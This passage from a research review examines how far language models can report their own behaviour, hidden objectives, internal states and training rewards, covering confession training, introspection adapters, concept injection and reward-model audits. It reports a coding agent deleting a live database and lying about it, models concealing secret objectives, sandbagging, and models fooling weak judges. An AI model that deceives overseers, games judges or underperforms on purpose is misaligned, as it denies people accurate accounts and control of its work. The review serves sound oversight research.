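| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

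Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking the model about itself, which suggests the answers came mostly from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. But when given only a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

On some tests the models behaved so similarly that there was little to learn about any one of them in particular. On others, especially those with tools and company policies to follow, most of the reliable variation was specific to individual models, but their self-reports still did poorly. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did not give measurably better self-reports than smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

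These results are compatible with those of Betley and colleagues, who trained a uniform policy into each model and compared models with opposite policies. Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a model would show more of a tendency that nobody had deliberately given it. A model could correctly describe itself as bold without being able to identify the situations in which it is boldest. To explain the contrast with Binder's results, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's activations can contain one answer as it processes a prompt, but no single pass contains a rate across many situations. Researchers test a model's access to its own activations by planting concepts there, but it is still unknown whether that access could support such broad self-descriptions.

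Training a model on records of its own behaviour can also make its self-descriptions out of date, because the training changes the behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, self-prediction improved for the kinds of question in the training data, but the models partly described what they used to do. Broad self-descriptions may track changes in behaviour better. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied versions of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning, for example on wrong answers to trivia questions. These versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original model did, and more harmful than they did after the researchers trained them back to normal.

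### A coding agent's account of itself

A model may have a good source of information for its answer and still not use it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites a report in *The Economic Times* that a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database, then lied when the user questioned it about the deletion.

The commands that a coding agent runs normally remain in the text it is processing, so this agent probably had a record of deleting the database. It's much less clear that it had a source for why it did so. Suppose it had said that it misread an instruction and mistook the live database for a test copy. The user might well have believed this, because programmers do make that mistake. But the explanation could be a guess based on how people account for accidents, and the user couldn't tell that from the wording. The deletion happened after the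 agent's training, so no training text could have described it. The conversation would contain the command, but not necessarily what led to it. By simulating its own answer, the agent might predict that it would run the command again, but that wouldn't give it the reason. A stored description of its general habits wouldn't explain one particular command.

### Training a model to admit what it was told

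Li and colleagues tried to make models more willing to answer truthfully. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a factual question and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second objective. In one, they told it to book travel for conference visitors, to use only American Airlines even though those flights cost far more, and to keep the airline requirement confidential. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

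They scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of admissions that were true and R is the share of real hidden objectives that the model admitted to. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 on average. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective and scored 0. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model.

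The hidden objective was always written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. The model reported the objective whether or not it had achieved it. The fine-tuned model could also report the objective, though less well, when the researchers gave it a record of a task that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. The experiment shows that training can make a model report its instructions more honestly, but not that the model can report what its training rewarded. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not apply to goals learned in training, because a model might pursue such a goal without being able to put it into words.

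The fine-tuned model may also be more candid partly because it is less obedient. When a user's request conflicted with the system's instructions, the original model followed the system's instructions 72% of the time and the fine-tuned model 61%. A model that follows instructions less often will also reveal more of what it has been told to keep secret. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

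### When the report is itself rewarded

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty during RL. After a model answers, a further message prompts it to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one and mentions anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an "anonymous tip line". A model that cheated can earn a reward for admitting it and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

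OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. If that is a share of all answers, it doesn't show what share of violations the model failed to confess. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

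Rewarding a report could teach the model to write whatever the judge likes. OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, and their true quality fell, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end it confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that giving a true account with evidence is usually easier than inventing one that holds together.

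This is plausible when the evidence is in the text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with false word counts and later confessed that the counts were wrong. A judge can check that confession by counting the words. But if the dinner assistant confessed that it had wanted to please its grader, the judge could not check this against the text, so it could only reward confessions that sounded convincing, much as the raters in the earlier example rewarded the reply "accuracy" whatever the company had trained for.

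OpenAI reports that most missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A reward for honesty can't give a model knowledge it doesn't have. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

### Reporting behaviours without the aim behind them

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, came closer to asking a model about a goal connected with reward. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have different known behaviours, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter that made each copy describe its own behaviour, and tested it on other versions of Llama with behaviours the adapter hadn't been trained to report.

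One of these was a reconstruction of the model that Anthropic had trained to satisfy the biases of reward models and to hide that aim. Without the adapter, the model admitted to 2 of its 52 behaviours. With the adapter, the model admitted to 16 over 100 questions, including one that its developers hadn't directly trained into it. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, which was the aim that connected the behaviours.

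An adapter trained to make models confess can also produce false confessions. Shenoy and colleagues attached such an adapter to two models that other researchers had trained to underperform deliberately, and 33.0% of the responses contained a claim of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of the responses from models with other hidden behaviours. A single claim therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose.

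These experiments give some support to claims like "I tend to choose the riskier option", at least when fine-tuning has instilled the tendency consistently and a comparison model without the tendency answers differently. They give less support to a model's account of when the tendency appears, and hardly any to its account of the tendency's purpose.

Even an accurate description of a learned goal wouldn't identify the training reward. Betley and colleagues' risk-seeking model was trained on examples of risky choices, so there was no reward to report. It might also have called itself bold if RL had rewarded risk, or had rewarded winnings in a game where the risky options happened to pay best. Its description reflects its policy, which any of these kinds of training could have produced.

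## What models can report about their current internal state

Researchers can check a model's description of a learned goal against hundreds of later choices, because the goal stays in the weights. But an internal state lasts only while the model processes a particular text. If the dinner assistant says it was thinking of soup while it wrote a sentence about pasta, its later suggestions can't show whether that was true. Researchers have to look at its activations from when it wrote the sentence, or change the activations and see whether the report changes too.

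### Competing definitions of introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) compares several definitions of introspection. Comsa and Shanahan require that a model accurately describe an internal state or mechanism, and that a causal process connect the state or mechanism to the description. Song and colleagues think this definition is too easy to satisfy, because a model could learn about itself by reading its own transcript, as anyone else could. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

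The two definitions give different results for a model that guesses its own temperature. Suppose a model writes a paragraph full of odd word choices and then says, correctly, that its temperature was probably high. The temperature caused the odd words, which caused the guess, so the guess meets Comsa and Shanahan's definition. But another model that reads the same paragraph can guess just as well, so the guess fails Song and colleagues' definition. Since temperature acts outside the network, a model that can't detect it might still be able to report its own activations.

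Lindsey sets four criteria. The first is that the model's description of its state must be accurate. The second is that the description must be grounded, meaning it would have changed if the state had been different. If a model calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so, its description is accurate but not grounded. The third criterion, internality, requires the state to influence the description inside the network and not through text the model has already written, which rules out the temperature guess.

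Lindsey's last criterion is the hardest to test. It requires the network to represent the state as its own before or during the report. Suppose a researcher stimulates the activations that make a model say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may write "I am thinking about love" just because the stimulation made the word "love" likely. That sentence would be true and would depend on the internal state, but the network would not have represented itself as thinking about love before it produced the word. Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this criterion.

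A report could meet all four criteria and still fail Song and colleagues' test. This would happen if a third party with access to the model's activations could identify the state more reliably with a probe that takes little compute than by asking the model.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Researchers usually don't know what a model's activations contain, so they have nothing to compare the model's reports with. Lindsey solved this by adding a known pattern to the activations, a method he calls concept injection. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. In some trials he added the pattern at one layer while the model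 answered, and in control trials he added nothing.

A language model judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and then named the right concept. The order matters because an injection makes the tested model more likely to write the concept's word, which it could then notice in its own text. In one failed trial, the tested model denied any injected thought, mentioned its "typical amphitheaters", stopped, and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters.

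In tests with 50 random words, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injection in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials. Since the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3%, a correct report multiplies the odds of an injection by at least about 7. The lack of a correct report lowers them by only about a fifth. In some trials, the model denied detecting an injected thought, but its wording still showed the injection's influence, as when it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

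Lindsey tested two more mundane explanations. Injections might make the model say yes to anything, but they didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. Injecting the concept of bread might also make the model more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread is an easy way to do that. He therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

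The model did much worse when the prompt didn't tell it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. He thought only two of the 50 replies after an injection suggested introspection. Asking a deployed model this kind of open question would probably give results closer to these than to the 20% success rate with no false alarms.

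Even a successful reply contains claims that nobody has checked. After researchers injected the concept "constellations" into Opus 4.1, the model named it correctly and added that the experience felt like a "sudden awareness" of Orion and the Big Dipper. The experiment supports the claim that the model detected and identified the concept, but Lindsey warns that the rest of the reply may be embellishment.

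### Whether the model meant to say a word

In another experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called the word an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the word if he had also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations while it read the sentence. Adding the pattern for another word didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern after the word had appeared. The answer therefore depended partly on activations from before the reply, not just on how well the word fitted the text.

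This experiment also shows that a grounded report can be wrong. The model hadn't chosen the word in either case, but with the pattern in place it claimed that it had. It also made up a reason for having thought of bread. A reader couldn't tell from the wording that the claim of intent depended on an earlier internal state but the reason was invented.

The effect was strongest when Lindsey changed a layer slightly past the middle of the network. Changing the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect in this test. He concludes that models probably use different mechanisms for the two tasks. A model that passes both tests may therefore have two narrow abilities that don't necessarily help it report why it gave an answer.

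### Tests that a model can pass without introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that researchers have been too quick to conclude that models introspect. In their view, a test shows introspection only if the model needs access to its internal states to pass, and if its report comes from a representation of those states rather than just from ordinary processing that happens to be sensitive to them.

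They first examined an experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues showed models short descriptions of actions, with labels calculated from the models' own activations. The models learned to label new descriptions, which seemed to require access to those activations. But in one version, the labels came from a probe trained to detect unethical actions, so a model could have sorted the sentences by their meaning, putting the one about a parent telling a crying baby "I hated her" in one group and the one about a loving parent in the other.

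Singh and colleagues retrained the probe after randomly shuffling the ethical labels. The new labels still depended on the model's activations, but they no longer matched anything obvious in the text. Llama-3.1's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. In another version, the labels came from the direction in which the activations varied most. Simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings (the numbers that represent tokens before the first layer processes them) predicted these labels at least as well as the models did.

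They found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. A model had to choose one of three labels to predict how strongly its activations favoured a fact it knew, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contained a false claim. Llama 3-70B had an accuracy of 0.46, but a classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 0.50. The models could have done as well as they did without access to their activations, though these results don't show that they lacked it. A model might also have useful access to some of its states and still be unable to report the arbitrary direction produced by shuffling.

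### Injected thoughts and odd prompts

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without an injection. But every injection puts the model in an unusual state, so a model that could detect only that something was odd might pass the test by calling it an injected thought.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but inserted text telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up. They used five open-weight models because outsiders can't edit Claude's activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much as Claude had in Lindsey's test, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also reported injected thoughts in the gaslight condition. The table shows how often the other three models did so.

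| Model | Nothing changed | Concept injected | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injected thought more than four times as often after a gaslight prompt as after a real injection. But in this version of the test, the models could report only an injected thought or nothing, and a gaslight prompt, which insists on a subject, is arguably an attempt to plant a thought.

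The researchers therefore added prompt manipulation as a third possible answer. With one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B answered "injection" for 40% of real injections and "prompt manipulation" for 38%. It answered "injection" for only 17% of gaslight prompts, so its answers contained some information about the source. But the 40% comes from the layer and strength at which the model was most accurate, so it overstates how well the model would do at a setting chosen in advance. With another wording, the model performed near chance.

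The results may not carry over to Claude. For Llama-3.1-70B, the best layer was the second of 80, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network. A change so close to the input is almost a change to the words the model reads, so it is less surprising that Llama confused the two. Singh and colleagues also accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. They conclude only that success in the two-answer test isn't enough to establish introspection, which leaves open whether models can introspect.

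Even a model that passed the three-answer test wouldn't satisfy their second requirement. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. The rule could be right every time, but few people would say it monitors itself.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspective access if the change is internal, the report depends on it, and the report isn't just a direct translation of the change into words. Much of this disagreement is about what to call the ability. Either way, a model's report of an unusual thought about bread is better evidence that its state is unusual than of what made it unusual.

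Lederman and Mahowald (2026) doubt that the report is good evidence about bread either. According to Singh and colleagues, they found that models could detect an injection but couldn't reliably identify the concept, and often guessed common words. Such guessing doesn't fully explain Lindsey's successes, since the model had to name the right concept without seeing a list and would seldom guess "amphitheaters". But the results do suggest that a model's claim that a concept was injected should be checked separately from its claim about which concept it was.

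### How an internal change becomes a report

Zou and colleagues studied the mechanism with a stricter task. Their prompt contained ten labelled tokens, and they injected a concept at one of them or injected nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The researchers read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model couldn't use its own text as a clue and no judge had to interpret the answer. They designed the task partly because Hahami and colleagues had found that injections push models towards "yes" in general.

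| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. These rates look much better than Claude's 20%, but the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in an earlier round. Performance also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama named a position in almost 87% of trials that had no injection.

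Random patterns of the same size didn't help the models find the position. That counts against the simplest version of the anomaly explanation, in which any large enough disturbance would help. Lindsey similarly found that Opus 4.1 detected random patterns only at much higher strengths, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. In each model, a set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, influenced whether the model reported any position. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, influenced which position it named.

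To test this division, the researchers combined the outputs of the gate heads from a run with an injection at one position with the outputs of the router heads from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the researchers instead gave the gate heads their values from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the router heads still carried the position. A model's denial that it is in some state is therefore weak evidence that the network contains no information about that state.

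The size of a change in the signals that gate heads read didn't explain well which concepts the models could locate. Concepts they located accurately produced only slightly larger changes, but the heads were much better aligned with those changes. A model may therefore mention a weak influence that its heads are well aligned with and leave out a stronger one.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried to recognise a grounded report without checking whether it was true. They repeated the experiment on invented characters' preferences with Qwen3-32B, again without training the model to report. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, those figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Someone who looked only at the choices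 would have seen little difference between the two checkpoints, although the self-reports had gone from poor to good.

They then made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter of the same character's preferences. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical proportions. Accurate reporters relied most on layer 38 for both tasks, while inaccurate ones relied most on layer 38 for reporting and layer 49 for choosing.

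We would expect this if the accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices. However, the researchers built every accurate reporter on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier checkpoint, so the measure might be detecting some other difference between the checkpoints. The measure also concerns lasting preferences, and nobody has yet shown that it works for a passing state.

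### Asking for a number

Researchers often ask models to rate their own states on a scale, and Anthropic has used such ratings in assessments of its models' welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with their activations. They tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion weights, each in 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. To make a probe for wellbeing, they compared a model's activations when it was told to act happy with those when it was told to act sad. They made the other three probes in the same way. "Wellbeing" here refers to a direction in the activations, and the researchers take no position on whether the models feel anything.

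After every reply, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy how happy the model was "right now", from 0 to 9. They didn't use the digit that the model would have written. Instead they calculated the expected digit,

rating = Σ i · p(i), summed over the digits i from 0 to 9,

where p(i) is the probability of answering i. Suppose a model gives 4, 5 and 6 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for an expected digit of 5.1. If the probabilities shift to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the expected digit rises to 5.3. The most likely answer is still 5, and a single sampled answer could be any of the three in both cases.

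The expected digit doesn't depend on random sampling. For wellbeing, its correlation with the probe was 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the most likely digit and 0.31 for a sampled digit. An ordinary user sees only a sampled digit, which would usually be a poorer guide than the ratings in this study.

The researchers read each probe twice, once over the reply before the question and once at the token where the answer begins. Among the combinations of model and state in which the rating clearly rose with the probe, the first reading explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings and the second explained 13.6%. These averages cover different sets, 13 of the 32 combinations for the first reading and 19 for the second. The second reading also comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly be detecting the number the model is about to give.

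The rating question itself changed the activations that the probes measured. Martorell and Bianchi compared the start of the model's answer with the start of its next reply in the original conversation, where the user had sent an ordinary message instead. The rating question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far, so the shift didn't depend on asking about feelings. An abrupt request for a single digit may be enough to cause it. A user who asks for a rating to learn how the conversation was going therefore gets a number that mostly reflects the model's state after the interruption.

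Adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But a rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the other three in only 9 of the 32. For example, Llama 8B's rating of wellbeing was much more closely associated with the probe for interest (0.77) than with the probe for wellbeing (0.10). A model's ratings of itself were also associated almost as closely with its ratings of the user as with its ratings of "the assistant". Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the corresponding probes fell.

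Larger models' ratings didn't better reflect either the model's state before the question or the particular state the question named. The largest model tested had 27 billion weights, so this doesn't settle how the leading models would do. The researchers also used only one wording for each question and didn't let the models reason first.

### A stated method and a traced one

Users ask how a model reached an answer more often than they ask what it is thinking of. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when adding two numbers. Its explanation mentioned neither of the two paths that researchers had traced, so judging by the trace, it fails Lindsey's criterion of accuracy.

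A single trace can't show whether the model's explanation was grounded. Researchers could test this by disabling the path that estimates the size of the sum and asking again. If the model then got sums wrong but its explanation still described carrying the 1, the explanation wouldn't depend on how the model adds. The same test would be useful for a model that really did carry the 1, because its explanation could be correct without being grounded.

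A model's method is probably harder for it to report than an injected concept. Lindsey kept adding the pattern while the model answered, so the state was still present when the model described it. The computation behind a sum has several parts in different layers, and it is over before anyone asks about it. The experiment with "bread" shows that later answers can depend on earlier activations, but the model only had to judge whether one word fitted them, not reconstruct a sequence of steps. It also made up an explanation of where the word came from.

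### Reading the activations instead

A model's activations may contain things its text doesn't, and researchers can read them directly instead of relying on the model's report. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern for that word was stronger than usual in their activations, and often remained so even when he told them not to think about it. In Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the output.

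Some activations may be impossible for a model to report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) studies which internal representations a model can put into words. "Global workspace" is a term from theories of consciousness for a limited set of contents that many mental processes can use at once. The model could report the soccer pattern described earlier. If a model can report only some of its representations, even an honest and accurate one would leave out the rest, and so would a method that reads activations by finding what the model could say about them.

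Probes don't depend on what the model can say, but a probe detects whatever distinguished its training examples, and the researcher chooses what to call it. Martorell and Bianchi trained their wellbeing probe on replies from models acting happy or sad, so it may measure cheerful expression rather than an underlying state. They also cite evidence that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text, so a low reading might reflect only the user's unhappiness.

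They tested their probes in two ways that didn't involve the ratings. First, they pushed the activations in opposite directions along each probe and had another language model judge which of the two replies sounded happier, more focused and so on. The judge picked the expected reply 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and state, compared with 50% by chance. Second, they told the models to express one state or its opposite, then removed the instruction and read the probe on the new reply. The reading differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations, and clearly in 31. Some probes were weaker. In two of the models, for instance, pushing harder along the impulsivity probe didn't make the judge more accurate.

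Without such tests, a disagreement between a probe and a self-report doesn't show which is wrong. Concept injection has the same problem, since Lindsey acknowledges that the patterns he injects may have meanings for the model besides the intended word. If a model reports "warmth" after he injects the pattern for "bread", the report may be mistaken, or the pattern may partly represent warmth.

Singh and colleagues' objection to self-reports also applies to probes. A probe trained to detect when the dinner assistant expects praise might have learned only to recognise compliments in the user's message, which a classifier that never saw the assistant's activations could do equally well. Researchers should therefore compare the probe with such a classifier, test the probe on messages that compliment somebody else, and measure its false alarm rate. If pushing the activations along the probe's direction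 also made the assistant suggest pasta more often, they would have good evidence that this state influences its suggestions.

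## Examining the reward function directly

The methods described so far study a trained model's behaviour, text or activations. A developer can also examine the training reward itself, which exists outside the model as code, data and other networks. She can test whether the dinner assistant's training rewarded short ingredient lists by writing the same recipe with a longer and a shorter list, running both through the reward calculation and comparing the scores.

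### The parts of a training reward

For a coding task, the reward may come from test code that runs the model's program. For an essay, it may come from another language model, which acts as a judge and awards points according to a written rubric. Training on human preferences adds a reward model and the data it learned from. Developers often combine several of these into one number,

total = w₁ · score₁ + w₂ · score₂ + … − penalties,

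and the weights can matter as much as the scores.

| Part | What someone with access can do | What an outsider can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Test code | Submit wrong programs and see which ones pass | Check whether the released model writes programs that fool tests |
| Rubric | Read which qualities earn points | Read the developer's published principles |
| Judge model | Have it score edited answers | Try a public model as the judge, with a guessed prompt |
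| Preference data | Count which features the chosen answers share | Study public preference data |
| Reward model | Score any response | Study reward models with public weights |
| Weights and penalties | Recalculate the total with one part removed | Compare the model's behaviour before and after an update |

The evidence available to outsiders is much weaker. Large developers rarely publish the reward models behind their products, so most research concerns open-weight ones. This research can show what kinds of fault occur, but not which of them affected a particular commercial model. For many tests, though, an auditor would need only permission to submit responses and read the scores.

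A description of a reward function is a poor substitute for its actual scores. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had a language model write reward functions for three simulated tasks, including setting lockdown rules in a pandemic. Even when the model had an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the functions it wrote often matched that reward no better than those it wrote without a description. These were control tasks, but anyone reconstructing a chatbot's reward from published principles faces a similar problem, because the principles don't come with relative weights.

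### Changing one feature at a time

In a controlled pair, two responses differ in only one feature. The dinner assistant's developer could take 200 recipes and put salt and pepper on one line of the ingredient list instead of two. The dish stays the same, so if the reward model consistently scores the edited recipes higher, it is responding to the look of the list. Comparing different recipes with short and long lists would be less informative, because dishes with few ingredients also tend to be quicker to make.

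Some features of a reply are hard to change without changing others. A language model that rewrites a reply to make it more polite may also tidy the grammar. Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back. They compare the two rewritten versions, so that incidental changes, such as tidier grammar, appear in both.

Controlled pairs also test only the features that someone thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to propose features. The explainer gets two responses, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and describes behaviours that might account for the difference. To check a description, the researchers add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. They then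 train the explainer to prefer descriptions that pass both checks.

The table shows how often descriptions passed both. The ranges cover three explainers of different sizes.

| Reward model under study | GPT-4o, without special training | Explainer before this feedback | Explainer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 36% | 32–33% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35% | 25–28% | 38–41% |
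| RM-Mistral-7B | 38% | 36–40% | 43–45% |

More than half of the descriptions still failed at least one check. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the descriptions would pass both checks, so the improvement is real but modest. The explainer may also have learned to favour behaviours that are easy to add and remove. A developer should therefore treat each description as a hypothesis and test it on many new pairs.

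### Searching for bad answers that score well

During RL, the model produces responses that no tester has thought of, so developers also need to look for bad responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made this search exhaustive by limiting answers to a single token. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. There were about 128,000 possible answers for the reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

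The smallest reward model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE". It gave some of its lowest scores to "killers" (−9.31), "pathologist" (−9.25) and "blacks" (−9.25). The researchers found that references to groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people scored systematically low across the models. They suggest that training against harmful content may be responsible, perhaps because the harmful examples often mention these groups. A reward model that penalises mentions of a group, rather than abuse of it, could teach a chatbot to avoid the subject.

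The search also revealed general distortions in the reward models, which overvalued common tokens. They distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones when the prompt asked for the greatest thing, and did the reverse when it asked for the worst.

An extreme score affects training only if the model being trained produces the answer that received it, and few chatbots would reply with a fragment of code. Longer answers are more realistic but too numerous to list, so Christian and colleagues used an automated search that repeatedly swaps tokens to push the score up or down. They found similar biases. Such a search can find bad answers that score well but can't rule out the existence of others.

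### Values inherited from the starting model

Two of the ten reward models were trained by the same developer on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of this difference.

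They used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency, which concerns individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). On 27 prompts asking for something like the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On 27 prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The Gemma-based models' ten best answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

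The language models that the reward models were built from had the same split in their token probabilities before any instruction training. The researchers also trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and report that the difference was "surprisingly durable". So a developer who reads every comparison in the preference data still doesn't know everything the reward model will favour.

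The study also calculated an implicit reward from the two families' probabilities, using the log ratio explained earlier. The plain ratio is misleading for tokens that neither model would ever write. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9, although nobody would notice the difference. The researchers therefore multiplied the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

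score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

That token's score is then almost zero, whereas a token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 0.32. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority. The measure recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. In all 21 comparisons between a Gemma and a Llama model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" when they measured the change from Gemma to Llama. But Llama didn't come from training Gemma on a reward, so these scores only describe how the two models differ.

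### What benchmarks leave out

A reward-model benchmark tests a reward model on responses whose quality people have already judged. RewardBench, the first with a public leaderboard, mostly measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues, 2025) uses new human-written prompts and usually offers one good response and three bad ones, which lowers the success rate of guessing from 50% to 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original.

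Nine of the ten reward models in the token search came from RewardBench's top twenty, yet they favoured different answers. A developer couldn't have learned from their ranks whether she was choosing a model that favoured "Love" or one that favoured "Freedom". RewardBench also counts correct choices without measuring how far apart the two answers' scores are, although that difference affects RL training.

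Good benchmark results may also fail to carry over to training. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, scores predicted well how often a reward model could pick the best of several finished responses. They predicted RL results less reliably, especially when the reward model and the model being trained came from different starting models. Some newer benchmarks concentrate on known weaknesses and are useful for detecting them. For example, He et al. used RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench to test reward models that they had retrained to ignore superficial features.

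### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A developer may want to compare two whole reward functions, for example to see how much retraining changed a reward model. Comparing the raw rewards would count differences that don't change the best policy, such as an added constant or the delivery robot's points for progress. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which removes these differences before comparing the functions.

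Its first step, as written out in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), replaces a reward r with

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[ γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′) ],

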